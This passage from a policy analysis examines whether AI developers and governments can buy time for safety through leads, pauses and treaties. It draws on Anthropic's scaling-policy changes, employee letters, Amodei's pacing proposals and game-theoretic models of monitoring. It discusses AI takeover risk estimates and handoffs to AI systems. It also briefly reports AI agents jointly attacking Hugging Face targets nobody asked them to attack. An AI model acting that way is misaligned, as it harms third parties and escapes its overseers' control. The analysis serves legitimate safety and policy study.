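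The plan works only if the lead is long enough, the leader slows down, the extra months make AI safer, and the effort to get ahead doesn't make everyone else hurry. Whether the extra months help depends largely on whether the leader uses the freed compute for safety research, as in Gan's scenario.

### From slowing rivals to slowing oneself

The argument that a lead makes AI safer depends on the leader slowing down as well as its rivals. Export controls and better protection of model weights can delay rivals, but they don't make the leader's own AI any safer. For that, the leader has to wait, which is a separate decision that different people may make years later, so a government can secure a longer lead for companies that then continue at full speed.

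In the earlier worked example, the leader reaches dangerous capability at month 18, the rival at month 24, and the safety methods are ready at month 27. Suppose export controls slow the rival by 3 months, so that it reaches dangerous capability at month 27, just as the safety methods are ready. The leader then has a 9-month lead and can choose how much of it to use.

| Leader waits | Leader arrives | Lead left | Leader too early by |
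| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 months | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 months | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 months | 27 | 0 | 0 |

If the leader waits the full 9 months, it arrives at month 27, at the same time as the rival and the safety methods, and its lead is gone. If it keeps a 3-month lead over the rival, it arrives 3 months before the safety methods are ready.

People count a lead twice when they expect to use the same months for safety work and to stay ahead. If a leader is 6 months ahead and waits 9 months, it must slow the rival by 3 + *k* months to still have a lead of *k* months.

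IFP hopes that a longer American lead will provide both time and leverage over China. It could provide both if Washington used the leverage first. If China agreed to limits while the United States was still ahead, both countries could slow down and the lead might survive. But if talks failed, every month the United States then waited would reduce its leverage.

A leader may also have more time than its lead suggests, because a rival's catch-up time can be longer than the lead. If catching up takes 12 months, as in Gan's main scenario, the rival in the example would arrive at month 30 even without export controls, and the leader could wait for the safety methods and still be ahead. Against Gan's stronger followers, the leader would have barely enough time to wait, or too little.

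### Getting ahead by going faster

A developer can also lengthen its lead by speeding up, but this lengthens its wait for the safety methods by the same amount. In the example, the rival still arrives at month 24 and the methods at month 27, so even if the leader used its whole lead to wait, it would be 3 months short whether or not it had sped up.

Speeding up lets the leader spend more of the time before month 24 with stronger models. That could be worthwhile if researchers learn much more from them than from weaker ones. But if the rival copies the leader's advances, it will arrive before month 24, and the leader will have even less time.

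Several developers may also plan to gain a lead and then use it for safety. Carlsmith points out that a leader has only as much time as its lead provides, which may not be much if everyone is racing, even for this purpose. If both developers in the example worked 25% faster, the leader would arrive at about month 14 and the rival at about month 19. The lead would shrink from 6 months to less than 5, while the wait for the safety methods would grow from 9 months to more than 12.

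Whether rivals hurry depends partly on what they expect each other to do. In Carlsmith's two-country example, each side has a reason to race mainly if the other does. Carlsmith thinks AI development may resemble a *stag hunt*, a game in which both cooperation and non-cooperation can be stable. A government that acts as if its rival is certain not to cooperate may therefore help cause that outcome.

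The stay-ahead argument has a problem because rivals can see a leader's new data centres and export controls but not its intention to slow down later, even if that intention is sincere. To convince rivals of its restraint, a leader would have to show some of it before it has a comfortable lead.

### What different amounts of time allow

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by the level of political will and how much time it provides for safety work. Several of the plans end in a *handoff*, in which people let AI systems take over developing their successors and making the main strategic decisions.

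| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Large safety investments and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Safety work with limited compute, and preparation for a plausibly safe handoff |
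| E | Almost nobody | None | Efforts to create more political will |

Plans B and C depend on a lead over rivals. Plan A gets its 10 years from international cooperation, so nobody has to be far ahead. Under Plan D, the team can't slow the company down and can only try to speed up safety work.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The difference can't all come from the extra time, because a world able to agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where the leadership and staff of AI companies matter most. The leader in the worked example needs 9 months, which would put it at the upper limit of Plan C.

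The AI 2040 project's draft alignment roadmap describes how a responsible company could use such a lead. The company would keep advancing until its models could automate AI research and safety research. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy enough for a handoff. It would keep the rest so that, after the handoff, the AI systems had time to build safe successors before competitors caught up.

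The roadmap puts the pause late because more capable models can do more of the safety work, though Gan's results mostly favoured an earlier pause. It allows exceptions. A company with a large lead could pause sooner and still have time for the later work. If American security is so poor that China advances mainly by taking American models and methods, an early slowdown would lose the United States almost none of its lead, because China would slow down too.

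The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, even for a company that follows the plan. It also predicts that real companies will behave much less reasonably than the plan recommends.

### What Anthropic promised

The argument also requires a leader that will use its lead to slow down when safety calls for it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks and mostly dealt with security, so they are weak evidence that a company would pause for many months. Anthropic's written commitments are more informative, because the company has had to decide in advance how much ground it would give up to competitors.

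Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

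Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the earlier version aimed to reduce the company's own risks to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

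In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the protections required at higher levels. RAND had judged that its highest security level was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

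Uncertainty about thresholds makes any promise of this kind difficult to keep. The impossibility of providing the protections is a weaker reason for dropping a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the case in which Anthropic couldn't provide them. The company could have technically kept the promise by making the higher levels easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Competition also played a part. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

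Anthropic still promises to delay AI development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Roughly speaking, such a model could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched.

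In Carlsmith's terms, the old policy could have required Anthropic to drop out of the race, while the promise about a lead requires the company to give up at most that lead. This promise is close to the stay-ahead argument written as company policy. But competitors often keep their newest models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The company also decides for itself whether a lead is significant. In the worked example, a leader with a 6-month lead might wait 4 or 5 months under this rule and then continue with 4 or 5 months of safety work still unfinished.

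The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' AI would be dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the company must describe how it compares with competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without scrutiny, but they don't require it to wait.

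*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that other companies have also weakened their promises. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no AI company's safety promises. If so, the change also makes it harder for a future leader to convince rivals that it will slow down.

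### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

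*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the center's more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's policy confirms that it withdrew the unilateral commitments. The statement also says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which poorly describes the February change, because the company published the new text with a long explanation. The signatories include both leaders of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so their agreement is not evidence that Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause unilaterally.

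Some critics may object to Anthropic staying ahead even if it would later slow down. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the common worry as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A lead gives a company power as well as time. Anthropic would give up some of that power if it used its lead to slow down, but outsiders can't be sure that it would do so.

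The share sale, which Hiscott and Hendrycks report raised more than $81 billion, may make that less likely, because investors who paid for a company at the frontier have reason to object if it lets competitors catch up. Pressure from the safety movement may also be weakening. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the movement, which helped create the company.

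Anthropic had responded to a similar accusation two months earlier. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy.

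That reply compares Anthropic with other developers. It may be true without solving the central problem, because a company can have better safeguards than all its rivals and still be many months away from adequate ones. In February, Anthropic gave a better answer to the charge about pausing, which was that a careful company that stops alone leaves frontier development to careless ones.

### Is it better to have a careful developer in front?

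In 2023, Holden Karnofsky made a fuller case for careful developers in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky argued that a company could do good even without a large lead, if it was reasonably competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could earn money for alignment research, develop security and governance practices that others could copy, and give worried researchers experience and influence. With a lead of several months, it could also use human-level AI for huge amounts of alignment research. If that research failed, the AI might still help produce convincing demonstrations of the danger.

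The history of Anthropic's scaling policy supports part of this case. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that the ideas later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for regulation. A company needs its competitors to take it seriously to have this kind of influence, but it doesn't need to be months ahead of them. If the company abandons a promise, others may follow that example too.

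One objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Karnofsky expected this effect to be small if the careful company never released anything more advanced than others had already released. He also thought most people advancing AI didn't believe in or care about extinction risk, so they wouldn't slow down if the careful company stayed out. If he was right about them, they also have little reason to hurry in response to its safety plans, though they might still hurry to avoid losing customers.

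His condition about releases is easier to meet for a company near the front than for one several months ahead. A company that keeps a stronger model private still advances the frontier, and it must pay for the model without selling it. The company faces more commercial pressure to release the model as its lead grows.

Suppose that in the worked example the careful developer is ahead, its rival isn't careful, and there are no export controls. If the careful developer uses up its whole 6-month lead, the rival builds the first dangerous system at month 24. If the careful developer had never joined the race, the rival would still have built that system at month 24, or later because it would have had less to copy. The rival could have built it sooner only if it had gained staff or money that otherwise went to the careful developer.

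Burning the lead therefore delays danger compared with racing to month 18, but usually not compared with staying out of the race. The careful developer's place at the front is justified only by what it does before the rival arrives. From month 18, either researchers would have to finish 9 months of safety work in 6 and the rival adopt the results, or the careful developer would have to persuade the rival or its government to wait another 3 months. Its stronger models could help with either task, which is the best reason to want it in front.

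Karnofsky nevertheless called support for AI companies the trickiest and most potentially harmful intervention on his list. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, he noted, a company can almost always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later. Anyone who helps a company stay in the race has to trust its leaders to recognise when that argument no longer applies, and he saw no failsafe way to judge whether they would.

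## Who is slowed by a pause?

A careful company that would fall too far behind by pausing alone may ask its government to make every company pause. The country would then be slowing itself, but the company's domestic rivals would slow down too, so Anthropic can favour a national slowdown even though it withdrew its promise to pause alone. Anthropic would lose little ground to OpenAI under such a rule, and the main loss would be to the American lead over China.

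### Four pauses

The table shows how four kinds of pause would move the three dates, from the position of whoever pauses.

| Who pauses | Own date | Nearest rival's date | Date safety is ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Later | Hardly moves (a domestic competitor) | Earlier only if the company moves compute to safety |
| One country | Later for all its companies | Somewhat later if the rival relies on copying (a foreign country) | Earlier if the rule moves compute to safety |
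| Two leading countries | Later | Later, because the rival pauses too | Earlier if both do safety research and share it |
| All countries | Later | Later, unless a secret project continues | As for two countries |

In every row, the safety date slips if the pause also stops experiments that safety researchers need.

Suppose the leading company in the earlier worked example has an American competitor that would reach dangerous capability at month 20. As before, the leading company would reach it at month 18 and the Chinese developer at month 24, and the safety methods would be ready at month 27. If only the leading company pauses for 6 months, its competitor builds the first dangerous system at month 20, so the world gains 2 months. If all American companies pause for 6 months, the first dangerous system arrives at month 24 and the world gains 6 months, but the United States loses its lead.

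If China joins that 6-month pause, the first system still arrives at month 24. China's participation preserves the American lead and makes a longer pause worthwhile. If both countries pause for 9 months, the leading company arrives at month 27, when the safety methods are ready, and China arrives at month 33. Without China, the first dangerous system would arrive by month 24 however long the Americans waited. A developer in a third country that was due at month 26 would limit a two-country pause in the same way.

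### From Anthropic's June call to the July letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The company disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI followed about a week later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes its proposal for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Both companies wanted the world to be able to slow down, but neither proposed doing so that month.

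The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, made a similar request on behalf of employees. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

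They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they left open what level of capability should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last and who should decide. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

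"Buy time" in the letter has to mean slowing oneself and one's rivals together, because the signatories say that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Developing the tools makes a joint pause easier to arrange if governments later want one, but it does not itself change any of the three dates.

The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier count that compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

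Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI thought the signatories were still understating the danger. Soares argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of a comparable disaster was 2–20% or 90%. Soares also doubted that security measures and stronger oversight, two of the letter's three uses for the time, would do much against a machine that keeps improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is near. The letter is therefore good evidence that many researchers want the option, but it tells us little about what they would do with it.

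### Three ways to act on it

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Ball argued that somebody needs a plan for one, and that having none "would be negligent".

The AI Futures Project went further and spent most of the following week drafting the four domestic rules described earlier. It takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level is developed within some jurisdiction, which can be a single country. It would prefer an international agreement, but thinks the United States could start with domestic rules because they need nobody else's consent. It would use the experience to extend the rules abroad.

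IFP's August recommendations would instead gain much of the time by extending the American lead and strengthening defences. The three positions are compatible, but they would delay different people. The AI Futures Project's rules would delay American companies straight away, and IFP's chip controls would delay Chinese ones. Ball's plan would delay nobody until a government used it. A politician who has promised to "buy time" could adopt any one of the three and disappoint supporters of the other two.

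### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents pursued a goal together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

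Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is the familiar argument for slowing down late in AI development, a stage he believes has arrived.

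The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

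The evaluators would not delay anyone by themselves, but the other two steps depend on having some way like this to check promises. From the American position, an agreement among democracies would count as slowing oneself. Only coordination with authoritarian governments would delay China by agreement.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which is true if the agreement includes China. If only democratic countries slow down, they have to give up some of the lead or delay China by other means. Amodei's November essay favours delaying China, and recommends coordinating with it on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In the worked example, where the lead is 6 + *y* − *x* months, the controls would increase *y* to offset some of *x*.

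In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The legislation it outlines would instead require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace frontier development more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

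Amodei used to give more weight to competition from China. Some American critics had argued against AI safety legislation by saying that China would jump ahead, and in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He still takes the danger seriously, but now thinks the United States can give up part of its lead.

Someone also has to decide how fast is too fast. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the present race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. The concern is reasonable, because a rule that slows every company equally keeps them in the same order. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX still responded favourably to the proposal. Outside evaluators could tell the public whether companies were keeping to a limit, but a limit the companies chose themselves might still be too loose.

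By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei notes. These measures make verification and communication easier, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

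### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

According to Axios, American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI. This objection applies mainly to a pause by one country, because a single company that paused would likely be overtaken by its American competitors first, and if China paused too, it could gain only by cheating.

A long American pause would give China the lead, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American methods to steal. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. China might also adopt similar rules, since it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe.

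The reply about copying holds only to the extent that China depends on copying. When Gan simulated stronger followers, which do more of their own research, the year shrank to 9 months or less. Speeding up again also requires Washington to notice in time, which is difficult if Chinese companies keep their best models private.

A country can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that the gap between a slower leader and its follower moves towards a resting size:

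resting gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) / share of the gap closed per month

In the earlier example, the leader is 100 units ahead and moves at 16.6 units a month. The follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research, and copying closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halves its speed to 8.3 units a month, the gap shrinks towards 37 units and stays there. The follower never overtakes as long as its own research doesn't speed up.

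But at 37 units, the follower could catch a halted leader in less than 7 months, compared with 12 at the start. The United States would keep its lead but lose nearly half the time it could later use for a complete stop. A government that wants to be able to pause fully at the most dangerous moment has to count this as a drawback of slowing down early.

In Gan's full scenario, both countries' compute grows and AI speeds up research. The leader stays ahead if it uses about 0.9% of its compute for capabilities, but loses the lead after about 20 months if it uses 0.5% for capabilities and a quarter for safety. These thresholds are low because Gan assumes the follower does little research of its own.

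### Rules that protect the leader and endanger the world

Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee safety, because a catastrophe can start with either country's AI. Gan calculated the risk to the world when the leader adopts various rules while the follower keeps racing and its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The figures are rounded percentages, so the last two columns may not add up exactly.

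| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe anywhere | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develops at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| Caps monthly risk | 97 | 49 | 47 |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87 | 51 | 36 |
| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41 | 11 | 31 |
| Pauses for 12 months, with freed compute for safety | 29 | 19 | 10 |

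Without a follower, the cap would lower the leader's risk by 10 points and the rule about older models would lower it by 7. A regulator who looked only at American companies would therefore approve of both. With the follower racing, both policies raise the risk to the world, because most of the delay they cause comes late. The follower nearly catches up while AI is at its most dangerous, so two countries, instead of one, run such systems for months. An early pause, by contrast, takes place while the follower's AI is still weak.

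This result counts against the cap that Gan simulated, but it doesn't show that every limit on risk would fail. Assessors could take foreign AI into account when they set a limit.

The more favourable figures also depend on how the race ends. Gan assumes that the danger stops everywhere when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can then defend the world. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99% at full speed and still 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months. The risk with the pause falls to 62% if safety research is equally productive in both countries, and to 47% if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

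On that assumption, a country that slows down alone does little for the world unless it also helps its rival with safety. Sharing safety methods is one way of speeding safety, and it reaches developers that domestic rules can't bind. But a rival may not use the methods, or may treat them as a reason to go faster.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios calls the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by rushing, no matter what the other does, so without outside enforcement both rush.

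Carlsmith argues that the race between countries may be easier to escape. In the earlier example, the extinction risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If everyone survives, you prefer a world order led by your country to one led by the rival, with a shared order in between.

Carlsmith gives no values for these orders, so suppose that yours is worth 1, a shared one 0.6 and the rival's 0.2, while extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. Your expected results are then:

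| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.29 |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too (0.29 against 0.08). If the rival holds back, you do slightly better by holding back (0.54 against 0.50). This also holds for the rival if it has the same values. The game therefore has two stable outcomes with these values, one where both sides rush and one where both hold back, which makes it a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

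With these values, holding back is the better choice for a country only if it thinks its rival is at least 84% likely to do the same. If safety research cut the risk of the slow path from 10% to 5%, that threshold would fall to 75%. A credible inspection system can give each country this confidence, even when neither wants to cheat.

Which game the two sides are playing depends on how much they value each outcome. If a shared order were worth only 0.5 to you and the rival waited, holding back would give you 0.45 and rushing 0.50. You would then rush whatever the rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared order were worth more than about 0.56, you would hold back as long as the rival did. Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. A government that put its own risk at 20% instead of 50% would expect 0.80 from rushing while the rival waited, and would not hold back. Convincing evidence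 of danger could therefore change what a government wants to do, which a treaty alone might not.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments are in a stag hunt, and warns that some may deny the danger or behave irrationally. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within a country, because national governments exist partly to solve such coordination problems. No equivalent authority governs both the United States and China. Creating one might reduce the risk from AI but concentrate power dangerously.

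### Plan A of AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how two governments might cooperate without such an authority. It details the cooperative plan in Greenblatt's earlier list. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue developing AI until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, pause there, and restart in 2040.

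During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited data centres, and they publish all their research, which makes cheating easier to notice.

Inspectors need to know that data centres serving customers aren't secretly training stronger models. If nobody prepared for this, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, engineers could instead convert data centres so that they run existing models but can't train new ones. Inspectors would also need to find any large stocks of undeclared chips, or governments would need to prevent them. The July letter asks Washington to support this kind of work, which would take longer than starting a pause at home because two governments would have to agree on the auditors.

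The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer than a pause by one country. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules can gain at most a year or so if China doesn't follow, while international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk to the world, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and the leader would lose its lead if it paused that long alone. But if the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

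China also has to want the agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A pause that freezes both countries where they stand preserves the American lead, which makes the United States more likely to accept it but China less likely to.

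### Why agreements have a clock

Even a pause that both countries want may become harder to maintain over time, and Gan concludes that such agreements "have a clock". While both countries comply, the gap between their best models stays the same but their compute keeps growing. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up with the leader's paused models.

Gan treats the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma and invents a value for each outcome a country could face. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If monitors catch a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own development and the result is an open race.

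Cheating doesn't pay if the chance *p* of being caught in time satisfies

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

which gives a *p* of at least 32%. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Monitors have to reach that 32% before the cheating follower catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from avoiding a race. In the main example, this limits monitoring to 0.056 expected detections per month.

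| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Detections per month needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The required monitoring becomes too expensive when catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. This happens at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation no longer works in the example.

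An agreement can last longer if it requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. Gan estimates that this would extend cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. If a country needed two months to restart after a warning, cooperation would end at month 10.9, 8 months sooner than without that delay.

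More evenly matched countries have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and were still 6 months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the assumed cost. The division of power matters too. If the leader could expect 55% of control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would fail after month 10.8. This is consistent with Salib's warning about a deal that keeps China second.

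The dates are examples, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan's game uses milder risks than the takeoff scenario. With the scenario's risks, an open race is so dangerous at first that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation works from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost immediately. If the countries are in a stag hunt, neither wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, so monitoring has to reassure them more than deter them.

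Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's limit of month 18.9 doesn't directly apply to it, because Plan A's pause would begin with much stronger AI than Gan's, which starts when AI has just automated coding. But Plan A's pause would also have a time limit if compute kept growing. If compute doubled every 3 months instead of every 6, Gan's limit would fall to month 10.9. If the two countries also agreed to stop adding compute, a secret project would gain no speed from waiting, and there would be less unused compute to release if the agreement collapsed.

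## Should AI labour be used to buy time or to solve alignment?

*AI labour* means research and other work that AI systems do in place of people. It could help keep a pause going, for example by making it cheaper to look for secret projects. It could also be used for the safety research that the pause is meant to leave time for. The supply of AI labour is limited because it requires compute that developers could use for something else.

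People have to choose how to divide AI labour between buying time and solving alignment if buying time means slowing rivals or slowing oneself. They don't face this choice if it means speeding safety, because solving alignment sooner is then a way of buying time.

### Three uses of AI labour

| Use | Examples | Date it can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying rivals | Designing better export controls, hacking into a dangerous foreign project to shut it down | The rival's |
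| Making restraint possible | Inspection tools, evidence of danger, help with negotiations | One's own, and the rival's if it agrees |
| Safety research and defences | Training methods, tests for deception, more secure software | The date safety is ready |

These examples largely follow Carlsmith, who calls the use of AI in military enforcement one of the scariest uses on the list. Some tools fit two rows. For example, a chip that reports what it is computing could let two countries verify a treaty, or let one enforce export controls on the other. The uses can also conflict, since using AI to make software harder to hack would weaken threats of sabotage.

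The most extreme use of AI against rivals is a *pivotal act*, an idea associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The first group with a powerful enough AI would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, in one decisive step. An AI able to do that could probably overpower humanity too, so the group would need to solve much of the alignment problem first. Success would also give the group enormous power over everybody else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, objected that no single act has to be decisive, because many smaller improvements can greatly reduce the risk.

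Milder ways of using AI against rivals have some of the same drawbacks. Carlsmith warns that the more one country relies on coercion to restrain another, the greater the risk of a war between great powers, which AI-powered weapons could make more destructive.

### If AI doubles every speed

If AI labour doubles the speed of everyone's work from today, the worked example's dates for the leader, the rival and the safety methods fall from months 18, 24 and 27 to months 9, 12 and 13.5. The leader then arrives 4.5 months before the safety methods instead of 9, but its lead over the rival also halves, from 6 months to 3. It still arrives with only two-thirds of the safety work finished.

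However, each month of delay now allows twice as much safety work. The leader has to slow down by 4.5 months instead of 9 to wait for the methods, and the rival by 1.5 months instead of 3. Companies and governments may accept a shorter delay more readily.

They may also have too little time to arrange it. Suppose a treaty takes 12 months to negotiate with or without AI labour, because AI doesn't speed up ministers and legislatures. If the leader would reach dangerous capability in 18 months without AI labour, the treaty would be in place 6 months before then. If AI labour made everything else twice as fast, the leader would reach it in 9 months, 3 months before the treaty was in place.

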